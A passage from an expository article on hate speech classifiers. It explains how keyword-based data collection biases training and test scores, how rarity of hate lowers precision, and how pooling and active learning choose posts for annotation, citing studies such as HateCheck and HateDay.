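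The same network flagged far fewer tweets when trained on Waseem and Hovy's labelled tweets. About 79% of its flags were correct, but it found only an estimated 13% of the hateful tweets. Its F1 was 22.8, compared with 48.9 for Gao's full system. A logistic regression trained on the same labelled tweets flagged 1.4 million, of which 9% were hateful. The recall estimates depend on a pilot sample with just 31 hateful tweets.

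### Changing only the slur

The tests so far compare different posts, which may differ in more than the keyword. A stricter test changes one word and leaves the rest alone. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) did this with AutoMod, the machine-learning filter that the streaming platform Twitch offers for live chat. They posted messages from four research datasets in channels they had set up so that only they could see them.

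At its strictest setting, AutoMod blocked 22% of the hateful messages. It blocked 6% of those from Latent Hatred and 7% of those from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that mostly contain no slurs. The researchers then took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had let through, checked that none contained a slur, and replaced the name of the group with a slur for it, after which AutoMod blocked all 110.

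AutoMod was right to block the versions with an added slur, because a slur makes a message worse, but it should have blocked the originals too. To test for the opposite error, the team had a language model write educational or supportive sentences using 20 sensitive phrases. At a moderate setting, AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses. Small changes to the spelling of sensitive phrases cut the share blocked from 100% to as little as 4%, though AutoMod still recognised most disguised versions of the n-word.

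It is unclear whether keyword sampling caused these results, because little is known about how Twitch built AutoMod. Some messages, most of them containing slurs, disappeared before reaching AutoMod, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that a separate blocklist removed them. Part of the reliance on slurs may therefore come from a deliberate rule.

### Large language models and implicit abuse

The classifiers that Wiegand, Yin and Gao tested are all small by current standards, and their scores are now mostly of historical interest. Large language models can classify a post from written instructions, without training on a hate speech dataset, so a keyword search has not necessarily shaped what they label as hateful.

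They do find more abuse without slurs. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) starts from 4,745 hateful posts in public datasets, including Davidson's and Latent Hatred. It rewrites each hostile view as a polite argument about safety or tradition, and adds a vaguer set that doesn't name the targeted group. The table shows the share of each set that each of several systems flagged as hateful.

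| System | Type | Original posts | Polite argument | Vaguest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateRoBERTa | Trained on hate speech data | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.3% |
| HateBERT (IMSyPP) | Trained on hate speech data | 77.9% | 38.0% | 17.0% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | Safety model | 71.2% | 16.5% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Safety model | 82.2% | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | General language model | 83.0% | 35.7% | 24.6% |
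| GPT5-mini | General language model | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | General language model | 97.4% | 73.5% | 42.0% |

On average, the three classifiers trained on hate speech data flagged 57% of the original posts and 17% of the polite arguments. Four small open language models flagged an average of 91% and 65%. The classifiers lost about 70% of their detections and the language models less than 30%, as one would expect if the classifiers depended more on hostile vocabulary.

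People didn't find every rewritten post hateful either. In a sample of 500, at least two of three annotators could infer a hostile view from 85% of the polite arguments and 64% of the vaguest versions, so GPT5-mini's 70% is not far below what people would flag. The newest models tested are from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

A more serious limitation is that the benchmark contains only hateful text, so a system that flagged everything would score 100%. Gemma's 97.4% could reflect an ability to distinguish hateful text from other text, or a tendency to label most text hateful.

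Su and colleagues also gave three small models the conclusion that a post leaves unstated, for example that the group harms the community. With this addition, Qwen3-4B flagged 92% of the vaguest posts, up from 23%. The researchers conclude that models fail because they don't reconstruct the argument, which is plausible, but the added sentence is itself close to an open statement of hostility.

### Large language models and harmless slurs

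HateCheck can also reveal false positives, because many of its test sentences are harmless. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) used it to test three language models not trained for the task. Llama-3 wrongly flagged 71% of reclaimed slurs, 26% of slurs used with a second, harmless meaning, and 94% of posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. For Flan-T5, an older model from Google, the rates were 48%, 37% and 85%.

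Llama-3's other results suggest that these errors came from too broad a definition of hate, although they resemble those of a keyword-dependent classifier. It flagged only 6% of harmless profanity, so it wasn't simply reacting to bad language, but it also flagged 62% of insults aimed at individuals, which HateCheck doesn't count as hate speech. For the third model, Mistral, a slur was often not enough to make it flag a sentence. It missed 39% of the hateful sentences that contained a slur, nearly the same share as when the hostility was implied (42%).

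Some of these rates come from few sentences. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), HateCheck has 81 sentence templates for reclaimed slurs and 30 for slurs with a second meaning, so one template in the second set changes the rate by more than three percentage points.

Classifiers do worse on real posts than on constructed sentences. In Chance and Chang's test on 300 posts containing slurs, WildGuard, a safety model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use and almost every derogatory one. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that called every slur reclaimed would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only when the prompt included definitions. WildGuard's makers designed it for chatbot conversations, which may explain some of its failure.

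Chance and colleagues searched for three slurs and added examples from existing hate speech datasets, then kept texts that Detoxify, another toxicity classifier, had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic, so the posts weren't a random sample of slur use. They also asked annotators to judge each post twice, first imagining that the writer belonged to the targeted group and then that the writer didn't. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the judgments that assumed the writer was an outsider.

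### Merged datasets

Few researchers now train on Davidson's or Founta's dataset alone. They combine many public datasets, so the old keyword searches still shape what new models learn. MetaHate, the best-known merged collection, contains 36 datasets. *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) reports that its creators reviewed more than 60 datasets and ended up with 1.67 million entries, of which 1.23 million were unique comments. About 21% of these are labelled hateful, and slurs and swear words are among the most frequent words in them.

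Merging datasets weakens shortcuts peculiar to one source. Suppose one dataset has 100 tweets containing "football", 95 of them abusive, and the datasets it joins have 900, of which 45 are abusive. In the merged collection, 140 of the 1,000 football tweets are abusive, so the rate falls from 95% to 14% and the word is no longer a sign of abuse. But if a slur is labeled abusive 80% of the time in every source, merging leaves that rate unchanged. Just over half of the datasets in Wang's survey used keyword sampling, so the link between slurs and abuse is the one most likely to survive.

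Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on two of three datasets combined and tested it on the third. Compared with training on the better of the two alone, the score rose by 2.7 points on AbuseEval and 0.7 on Founta, and fell by 0.5 on Davidson. The improvement was mostly in recognising abuse in general, and less in recognising posts without keywords.

ELECTRA, the best model Chapagain and colleagues trained on MetaHate, had an F1 of 89.8. A much simpler classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, reached 83.8, so word counts alone predict most of MetaHate's labels. The 89.8 overstates how well ELECTRA detects hate, because it is an average dominated by harmless comments. Based on the published counts, ELECTRA found 85% of the hateful comments, but 29% of the comments it flagged were not labeled hateful, which gives an F1 of 77 for the hateful label. The test comments were a random tenth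 of the same collection, so they share any gaps in its 36 datasets.

In *Efficient Hate Speech Detection*, El-Bahnasawi (2025) combined two datasets that were themselves merged collections, the Unified Human-Curated Moderation Dataset (about 237,000 entries) and the English Hate Speech Superset (about 360,000). Removing duplicates and long texts left about 530,000 posts, a third of them hateful. The model trained on these posts scored 85, and El-Bahnasawi acknowledges that it has trouble with coded language and sarcasm.

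His system also filters posts by keyword before classifying them. The filter blocks any post that matches a set of slurs, extremist hashtags and similar terms, and passes the rest to the classifier. This saves computing time, but it also blocks posts that use a listed slur in a reclaimed sense, even if the classifier could recognise that use.

### Adding counterexamples

The most direct remedy is to add training posts that contradict the shortcut. For Waseem and Hovy's dataset, Wiegand and colleagues recommend adding random tweets that contain words such as "football" and "announcer", because nearly all of these will be harmless. Very few may be needed. Take 100 tweets with "football" of which 95 are abusive, in a dataset where 35.3% of all tweets are. If 5% of random football tweets are abusive, then adding *n* of them brings the abusive share of football tweets to

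(95 + 0.05*n*) ÷ (100 + *n*)

This equals 35.3% when *n* is about 197, at which point "football" no longer helps predict the label. Finding all the words that need this treatment is difficult, and Wiegand and colleagues warn that the dataset has misleading words beyond the obvious ones.

Counterexamples for slurs take more work to label because someone who understands the usage has to read every tweet, whereas a researcher can safely assume that a random football tweet is harmless. Adding harmless examples also won't teach a classifier to recognise abuse that contains no keywords.

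Wiegand's team collected implicit abuse in 2022 by searching for a sentence pattern, group names followed by a negative verb, instead of slurs. In *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier trained on those sentences could recognise implicit abuse of groups in more varied tweets from AbuseEval. They then moved a fifth of the varied tweets, about 160, into the training data and tested on the rest.

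| Classifier | Same sentence pattern | Varied tweets | Varied tweets, after adding about 160 to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.3 | 53.2 | 64.5 |
| Random forest | 70.6 | 51.3 | 71.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 58.6 | 71.4 |

The sentence pattern had evidently become another shortcut. Differences in the targeted groups explain only part of the drop in scores, since scores were still only 52 to 65 on abuse of the four groups in Wiegand's data.

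The recovery in the last column is large for 160 tweets, but sentence patterns may explain only part of it. In Wiegand's data, the classifier has to separate abuse of groups from harmless remarks. In the varied tweets, it has to separate abuse of identity groups almost entirely from other kinds of abuse. The added tweets would have taught the classifier this new distinction along with the new sentence structures. When Parent and colleagues substituted harmless tweets for everything that wasn't abuse of an identity group, scores stayed low, but they didn't repeat the training experiment with that version.

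### Penalising or deleting keywords

Another approach leaves the data alone and changes what training rewards. A training program normally minimises the classifier's errors. It can also penalise dependence on listed words:

total loss = classification error + λ × (effect of the listed word on the score)²

The program measures the word's effect by scoring a post with and without it. In the one-feature classifier for Founta's dataset, the scores are 1.56 and −2.39, so the effect is 3.95 and its square is 15.6. A larger λ strengthens the penalty and pushes the word's weight towards zero.

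Whether the penalty helps depends on what else the classifier can use. The one-feature classifier has nothing else, so with a very large λ it gives every tweet the same score and flags none, and its accuracy falls from 88.8% to 67.9%. A model that reads the whole post can shift weight to the surrounding words, but only if the training data shows which of them matter. If the abuse in that data almost always contains a slur, the penalty removes the main evidence without helping the model recognise abuse that contains no slur.

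Deleting words is the extreme form of the same idea. Wiegand's deletions lowered scores by 4 to 6 points on the test data from Waseem and Hovy's dataset. The benefit should appear on other datasets, where football tweets are mostly harmless, but the team reported the deletion results only for Waseem and Hovy's data.

### Explaining the difference in the prompt

A developer can describe reclaimed use in a language model's instructions instead of retraining the model. Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 45 to 64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones.

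Chance and Chang interpret this as a general lowering of scores that doesn't make the classifier better at telling the two uses apart. That may be slightly too harsh, since scores for reclaimed posts fell twice as far. But a developer could get much of the same gain by raising the flagging threshold.

Other models repeated the wording of the definitions without applying them well. After the prompt described reclaimed use in terms of "pride" and "camaraderie", those words appeared throughout the models' explanations. The previously absent word "reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. Llama 3 also changed some of its decisions, and more of the changes were wrong than right.

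## Why test scores on keyword-collected data mislead

Researchers usually test a classifier on posts held out from the dataset it was trained on. If that dataset was collected with a keyword list, the test posts contain the same keywords as the training posts and lack the same kinds of abuse. The test then contains almost no hate without slurs, so a classifier that never learned to recognise it can still score well.

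Test sets collected with a keyword list can overstate recall. On the pooled dataset, BERT caught 55% of hateful tweets with a listed word and 27% of those without one (the second figure comes from only 15 tweets). A test set drawn with the list would always give a recall of 55%. On a platform where the list matches 69% of hateful posts, BERT's true recall would be 46% (0.69 × 55% + 0.31 × 27%). Where the list matches only 6%, as hate words do on Nigerian Twitter, it would be under 30%.

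### Tests written by hand

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues avoided this problem in *HateCheck* (2020) by writing test posts instead of collecting them. They decided what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. Of the 29 tests, 18 cover different ways of expressing hate, and 11 contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Most of the sentences come from templates with a slot for a slur or for one of seven groups. Five annotators checked each sentence, with almost perfect agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93), and 3,728 sentences remained.

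The harmless sentences are useful for exposing shortcuts. Two BERT models correctly classified only 13% and 12% of sentences like "No [group] deserves to die", and Perspective only 4%. SiftNinja, a commercial filter, classified 96% of them correctly, but mainly because it flagged so little, catching just 8% of the sentences that openly state hatred of a group.

A classifier's score on HateCheck doesn't predict how well it will do on a platform. HateCheck's sentences average nine words and make sense without context, and 68.8% of them are hateful. It also leaves out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

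### Scores on random tweets

With HateDay, the one-day Twitter dataset, researchers can compare these tests with ordinary posts. Tonneau and colleagues labelled 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, 240,000 in all. They ran public classifiers on these tweets, on HateCheck and on a random tenth of the existing academic datasets.

They measured performance by average precision, which reflects how well a classifier ranks hateful posts above others. Posts are sorted from highest to lowest score. The precision at each hateful post is the share of posts ranked at or above it that are hateful, and average precision is the mean of those values. If the only three hateful posts rank first, fourth and tenth, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) ÷ 3, or 60%. A classifier that scores posts at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of posts that are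 hateful.

Across all systems, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. The table gives the overall means and some individual results.

| System | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, mean | 87.2% | 40% | 9.4% |
| English, HateXplain model | 74.3% | 47.2% | 2.5% |
| English, Facebook's RoBERTa model | 98.7% | 55.3% | 4.2% |
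| Spanish, RoBERTuito | 87.0% | 72.6% | 8.2% |
| Indonesian, DeHateBERT | – | 90.2% | 3.5% |
| German, GAHD model | 97.2% | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| French, Perspective | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |

Random scoring would get about 69% on HateCheck and 0.7% on the average random sample, so 87.2% on HateCheck is less impressive than it looks, and 9.4% on the random samples is better than it looks. A single HateCheck score also hides the failures the suite was designed to find. Perspective had an average precision of 95.1% on the English version, although an earlier release had misclassified nearly all the negated sentences. The test is easier in other languages for classifiers that wrongly flag harmless uses of slurs, because *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) leaves out reclaimed slurs and slurs with a second meaning, which have no direct equivalents in most of its languages.

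Some of the academic scores are probably also too high because the academic collections combine all the public datasets for a language, so a random tenth may well include posts that a model saw in training. That might explain the 90.2% in Indonesian.

The 9.4% figure gives equal weight to strong and weak systems. It includes two small language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, which labelled each tweet three times. The tweet's score was the share of "hateful" answers, which can take only four values and so ranks tweets crudely. The best system for each language averaged 23.1% across the European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

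The earlier Nigerian study by Tonneau and colleagues found a similar contrast. The best model trained on their keyword and active-learning samples together reached about 83% average precision on held-out tweets from those samples and 90% on the high-scoring sample, but only 34% on random tweets. A model trained on HateXplain, a dataset of posts in American English, scored 84.2% on held-out HateXplain posts and 0.6% on random Nigerian tweets. It mistakenly gave very high hate scores to "ya k\*ke", a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you" whose second word is an antisemitic slur in the United States.

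### What rarity does to precision

We can't attribute any of these gaps to keyword lists without first accounting for how rare hateful posts are. Precision depends on their prevalence, as well as on recall and the false-positive rate (the share of non-hateful posts that the classifier flags).

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The table shows how a hypothetical classifier would perform on 10,000 posts as hate becomes rarer. The classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

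| Share hateful | Where hate is about this common | Hateful and flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.8% | HateCheck | 5,504 | 156 | 97% |
| 33.3% | Nigerian keyword sample | 2,667 | 333 | 89% |
| 0.7% | HateDay average | 56 | 497 | 10% |
| 0.29% | The 2026 Twitter study | 23 | 499 | 4% |
| 0.16% | Random Nigerian tweets | 13 | 499 | 2.5% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. Only the number of harmless posts differs, which changes the number of false alarms. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns against keeping every example of the rare class while discarding most of the common one. That may be reasonable in training, but in testing it inflates precision and F1.

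Average precision has the same weakness because it is calculated from precision. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows that the whole curve shifts with the ratio of positive to negative cases, and remarks that this seems not to be well known. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a medical study, points out that a perfect ranking still scores 100% at any prevalence. But when positive cases are rarer, each false alarm near the top of the ranking lowers the score more.

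According to *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020), a team can also use the formula to calculate precision for the mix of hateful and harmless posts it expects in use, after measuring recall and the false-positive rate on a test set with any mix. This holds only if the test set's hateful posts are typical of hateful posts in general and its harmless posts are typical of harmless ones, and keyword sampling breaks both conditions.

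### How much is left for keyword selection

The Nigerian results can be used to roughly separate the two causes. When a classifier ranked the tweets, the top 1% contained 60% of the hateful tweets and the top 10% contained 76%. In the 2026 study, the top 3.2% contained about half of the hateful tweets. Each pair of percentages can be converted to a false-positive rate, which the formula uses to calculate the precision the same classifier would have if a third of the tweets were hateful.

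| Random tweets | Recall | False-positive rate | Actual precision | Precision if a third were hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, top 1% | 60% | 0.9% | 9.6% | 97% |
| Nigeria, top 10% | 76% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 79% |
| Eight languages, top 3.2% | 50% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 89% |

About 28% of the tweets in the Nigerian keyword and active-learning samples are hateful. Interpolating between the two Nigerian points at that share gives an average precision of about 82%, close to the 83% measured on the held-out tweets. The estimate is rough because the random sample has only about 48 hateful tweets, but it suggests that the rarity of hateful tweets alone could account for nearly all of the drop from 83% to 34%. Tonneau and colleagues also name rarity as a possible reason.

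This doesn't mean keyword selection is harmless, because the held-out set is far more varied than a pure keyword sample. Most of the Nigerian training tweets came from active learning, and nearly three quarters of the hateful tweets collected that way contained no hate word. Keyword selection can also have two opposite effects on test scores that partly cancel out. It leaves out hate without slurs, which is hard to detect, but also most ordinary harmless posts, which are easy to classify.

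On the pooled dataset, BERT wrongly flagged 17% of harmless tweets with a listed word and 4% of those without one. Suppose that 0.29% of a platform's posts are hateful, and that listed words appear in 69% of the hateful posts and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Estimated from a keyword test | On the whole platform |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 55% | 46% |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 4.7% |
| Precision at 0.29% prevalence | 0.9% | 2.8% |

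After correction for the rarity of hateful posts, the keyword test overstates recall and understates precision. Without that correction, its precision would be 62%, with a third of the posts hateful. Readers can't detect these distortions from a single score on the keyword test.

Perspective's French results suggest that scores can depend heavily on how hard the harmless posts are to tell from hate. Its average precision was 40.1% on academic data and 37.7% on random tweets, although hate is far rarer in the tweets. That rarity alone should have made the score on the tweets much lower, so something else must make the academic posts harder to rank. Perhaps more of the harmless ones contain abusive words, or the datasets define hate differently.

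To isolate the effect of selection on a test score, researchers would have to run one classifier on two test sets with the same share of hate, one drawn from keyword matches and the other from random posts. Neither HateDay nor the Nigerian study does this, but the Nigerian study does isolate the effect of selection on training. The team cut its keyword sample and its active-learning sample to the same size and mix of labels, trained models on each, and tested them all on the same random tweets. Models trained on the active-learning tweets consistently did better. Neither the rarity of hate in the test tweets nor the amount of training data can explain the difference, since both were the same for all the models.

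### Choosing the wrong model

A misleading test does more damage if it changes which model looks best. Ofcom's *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, compared Perspective with the HateXplain model on HateXplain's own test set. The HateXplain model found most of the hate speech, while Perspective missed most of it. On HateDay's random English tweets, Perspective did better, with an average precision of 10.1% compared with 2.5% for the HateXplain model. Ofcom sensibly concluded from its result that researchers should check a ready-made classifier on posts from the platform they are studying.

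The ranking of models doesn't always change with the test set. In the Nigerian study it stayed much the same across all three test sets, perhaps because most of the models were trained on the same tweets. A keyword test may therefore be good enough for choosing between two models with the same training data, even if its scores are wrong.

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat many of these comparisons because Perspective API, the best scorer in all eight languages of the 2026 study, will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for how the field measures toxicity.

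### Which groups the datasets cover

A keyword list also affects which groups the hate in a dataset targets. HateDay compared the targets in existing datasets with those in the random tweets, using a dataset's search terms to infer its targets when the documentation didn't name them. In two thirds of the languages and countries, political hate was much more common in the tweets than in the datasets, while religious hate tended to be less common.

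Tonneau and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how closely the two sets of proportions matched in each of the 12 languages and countries. The best model's average precision on random tweets was higher where the match was closer (a correlation of 0.76, p = 0.003). Performance was not significantly correlated with the amount of labelled data (−0.47, p = 0.127). English had 590,142 labelled posts and a best score of about 10%, while French had 18,071 and a best score of 38%.

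The hateful tweets that the classifiers missed fit this explanation. Among those that the best model did not rank in the top 1%, attacks on political groups were over-represented in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks on women or men were over-represented in seven samples. Religious hate was under-represented in 10 samples.

The correlation is suggestive, but it rests on only 12 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.93. The best model was usually Perspective, whose training data isn't public, so the public datasets are only a stand-in for what it learned from. Prevalence again affects the scores too. India had the most hate (1.7% of tweets) and the highest score (42.9%), while Kenya had 0.2% and 9.1%. Relative to random scoring, Kenya's result is better, at about 45 times chance compared with 25 for India.

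Different definitions of hate also contribute to the mismatch, because many classifiers learned from data whose definitions left out political groups. The 2026 study's definition also leaves them out, and the best scores under it were still low, from 2% in Turkish to 31% in French, though hate was also rarer.

### Offensive posts at the top of the ranking

Many of the false alarms are merely rude posts. In the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues found that 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% by hate score were offensive but not hateful. In HateDay, offensive tweets made up a larger share of the highest-scoring tweets than hateful ones did in Arabic, English, Portuguese, the United States and Kenya. The problem was worse where offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by a wider margin. This pattern is consistent with classifiers treating swear words as evidence of hate, though the study can't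 show whether they learned this from keyword-collected data.

Other high-ranking tweets quoted hate speech without endorsing it. In one, the writer asked whether it was "the political scientist" who had called Ukrainians subhuman. Some high-ranking tweets were replies that might have been hateful, but the annotators couldn't tell without seeing the rest of the conversation.

Large language models have the same problem. The 2026 study also tested GPT-5.1, a general OpenAI model that is no longer current, with a prompt that defined hate speech and excluded general profanity from it. The model achieved high recall only at very low precision.

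This standard is hard to meet because hate is rare. Suppose 0.29% of tweets are hateful and a classifier catches 80% of them. For half of its flags to be right, it can wrongly flag no more than about one in 430 harmless tweets. Human annotators would struggle too, since they agreed only moderately on the three labels. Some of the false alarms must be tweets that another group of annotators would have called hateful.

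### What this means for human review

Only about one in 22 of the tweets that the 2026 study's classifiers rank in the top 3.2% is hateful. A platform that relied on a test with keyword-collected data might expect nine flags in ten to be right. If it automatically removed every flagged post, it would delete a lot of harmless speech.

The ranking still helps moderators, who can start with the highest scores and work down, because the top 3.2% has about 16 times as much hate as a random selection of the same size. Nigerian Twitter has about 920,000 tweets a day, of which about 1,470 are hateful. Reading the top 1%, or 9,200 tweets, would find roughly 880 of them. If three people read each tweet at 100 tweets an hour, that takes about 35 moderators working eight-hour days. Finding 76% of the hateful tweets instead of 60% would take ten times as many moderators.

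Larger markets are much harder to cover. In most of HateDay's languages and countries, moderators who read the top 1% of tweets would find only 20% to 40% of the hateful ones, and they must read at least 10% to find more than 80%. For English, 10% is 5.1 million tweets a day, which would take about 19,000 moderators to read on the same assumptions.

Moderators can prevent most of the exposure without finding every hateful tweet. In the 2026 study, two thirds of hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares after ten minutes, and 11% of all hateful tweets drew 80% of the engagement. Tonneau and colleagues therefore simulated a queue that combined the hate score with early engagement.

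| Goal | English only | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets | 1.3% of revenue | 7.9% of revenue |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 8.2% of revenue | 16.6% of revenue |

The costs are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, the same system would have prevented about a quarter of the engagement, on average across the six languages with staffing figures. The simulation assumes that moderators act soon after a tweet appears and recognise every hateful tweet they read. The second assumption is optimistic, because the study's annotators often disagreed.

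## Other ways to choose text for annotation

Besides keyword search, researchers can get more abuse than a random sample contains by using classifiers to select posts, collecting from particular accounts or forums, or having people or language models write examples. Each method has its own bias, and several of them start from data collected with keywords.

### Pooling

Pooling comes from research on search engines, which faces a similar problem. Very few documents in a collection answer a given query, and nobody can read them all. Several systems select documents, and people judge only those. By 2021 the US standards agency NIST had been building test collections this way for nearly 30 years.

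*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* applies the idea to tweets. The team collected a large random sample from Twitter and trained five kinds of classifier, from naive Bayes to BERT, on each of five existing datasets, which gave 25 models. Every model scored every tweet, and tweets that scored above a threshold on at least one model entered the pool. The team then drew tweets from the pool at random until it reached its annotation budget.

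The random draw at the end is important because annotators found fewer forms of hate when they labelled only the highest-scoring tweets. A lower threshold lets in more ordinary tweets, which adds variety but reduces the share of hate. With a threshold of zero, pooling would be the same as random sampling.

Annotators found that 14.1% of the pooled tweets were hateful. Unlike the hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, the pooled tweets came from many people. Only seven of the 9,534 authors had written more than two. Labelling cost about 5,000 dollars for 9,667 tweets, including the pilot rounds, with three workers per tweet, or 52 cents a tweet and about 3.70 dollars per hateful tweet.

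The labels are not very reliable. Workers agreed in 72% of cases, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.16. The team points out that kappa can be very low when one label is much more common than the other, and a measure less sensitive to this imbalance gave 0.58. In the pilot rounds, workers also marked many pornographic tweets as hateful, so the team had to revise the instructions.

### Active learning

Active learning needs only a few labelled posts to begin. A classifier trains on them and scores the unlabelled posts. Annotators label a batch chosen by score, and the classifier retrains on all the labelled posts. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

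Researchers have to decide which classifier scores to favour. If four posts have scores of 0.97, 0.80, 0.52 and 0.03, and there is money to label only one, a team that wants to find hate labels the post at 0.97, while a team trying to improve the classifier usually labels the one at 0.52, where the classifier is least certain.

The pooling team compared both rules with random selection by replaying the labelling of 4,725 pooled tweets. A logistic regression started with five hateful and five harmless tweets and chose one tweet at a time. Choosing the highest-scoring tweet worked best, especially early on. It found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half the labels, which is roughly 534 hateful tweets among 2,362, or 23%.

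The team also reports an F1 of at least 0.9 at that point. This score combines human labels for half the tweets with predictions for the other half, so half the answers are correct by construction. All the tweets had also already passed through the pool. The experiment therefore shows that active learning can reduce the number of labels needed after pooling, but not that it can work without pooling.

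Tonneau and colleagues ran active learning on a full random sample for their Nigerian dataset. They trained a version of BERT on the 1,607 tweets from their keyword sample and used it to score 100 million random tweets. Annotators labelled 100 of these and the team retrained the model, repeating the process 25 times. To choose each 100, the team divided the 10 million highest-scoring tweets into five bands and drew equally from each, rather than taking the top 100. The table shows the draw in the last five rounds.

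| Rank by hate score | Tweets in band | Tweets drawn | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 1 in 50 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 20 | 1 in 450 |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 90,000 | 20 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 100,001 to 1 million | 900,000 | 20 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 9 million | 20 | 1 in 450,000 |
| Below 10 million | 90 million | 0 | None |

A quarter of the tweets chosen this way were hateful, compared with a third of the keyword sample. But active learning found more varied hate. Tonneau and colleagues converted each hateful tweet to an embedding and measured the average distance between pairs. The distance was 0.139 in the keyword sample, 0.152 in the active-learning sample and 0.172 in the random sample. By this measure, active learning closed about 40% of the gap between the keyword and random samples.

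This variety probably explains why models trained on the active-learning tweets did better on random tweets than those trained on the keyword sample. The gain was especially large for models not previously trained on African text, such as BERTweet. Tonneau and colleagues recommend labelling a small keyword sample first and spending the rest of the budget on active learning.

This advice seems to depend on how rare the target is. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) tested active learning on German TikTok comments about immigration. The researchers tried four selection rules with four language models, repeating every run ten times and labelling up to 530 comments in each. No rule reliably beat random selection. About 22% of comments in the human-labelled test set were hostile to immigrants. At that rate, a random batch of 50 contains about 11 hostile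 comments, so there is little need to look for them. A random batch of 100 Nigerian tweets, by contrast, would usually contain no hateful ones. The study also used different rules, which chose comments the model was uncertain about or a varied set of comments, rather than those most likely to be hostile.

### What the starting data passes on

Pooling favours tweets with familiar slurs because its classifiers learned from older datasets collected mostly with keywords. The organisers of a 2020 hate speech competition had the same problem when they tried to avoid handmade word lists. They trained a deliberately weak classifier, with an F1 of about 0.5, on earlier datasets, then sent annotators the tweets it flagged and 5% of those it rejected (Mandl, Modha and colleagues, 2020, *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020*). For English, the earlier datasets were the previous year's competition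 data, which the organisers had collected with keywords, and OLID, which AbuseEval relabelled.

Half of the 3,708 tweets in the English training set were hateful, offensive or profane, but 74% of that half were merely profane. Only 158 tweets (4% of the set) were hateful. In Hindi, profane tweets made up only 17% of those with a negative label. One reason may be that the Hindi classifier was trained partly on a different dataset, but people may also swear less in Hindi tweets.

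Active learning can move away from its starting data because annotators correct the classifier in every round. Suppose the first posts contain a slur beside the word "deport". The classifier learns to associate both words with hate and gives a fairly high score to a post that says only "deport them all". Once annotators label that post hateful, the classifier can find others like it. But the joke about people who are good at mowing lawns shares no vocabulary with the starting posts and may never rank high enough for an annotator to read it.

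Keywords also limited the Nigerian sample more directly. In the first ten of the 25 rounds, the team considered only tweets that named one of the targeted groups, so a hateful tweet that referred to its target only as "they" could not be selected until round 11.

### Boosted random sampling

Founta and colleagues raised the share of abuse in a random sample of 70,000 tweets by adding 10,000 tweets that contained a listed word and had a strongly negative sentiment score. Before labelling the full set, they adjusted the filters and the labels in trial rounds with 300 tweets, a third of them selected with the filters.

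The procedure was cheap. The 400,000 judgements, five for each of 80,000 tweets, cost about 2,000 dollars at the team's starting rate of 5 cents for ten tweets, or about 14 cents for each abusive or hateful tweet.

The random part can still be used on its own, for example to estimate prevalence or to test a classifier, if the published file marks which tweets belong to it. Training a classifier on both parts together is riskier, because the boosted part supplies abusive tweets with listed words, while most of the harmless tweets come from the random part and contain none. The sentiment filter strengthens this contrast by excluding many friendly uses of swear words, even though a classifier needs such examples to learn that a swear word isn't always abuse. This probably contributes to the strong link between keywords and labels in Founta's dataset.

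### Choosing accounts and communities

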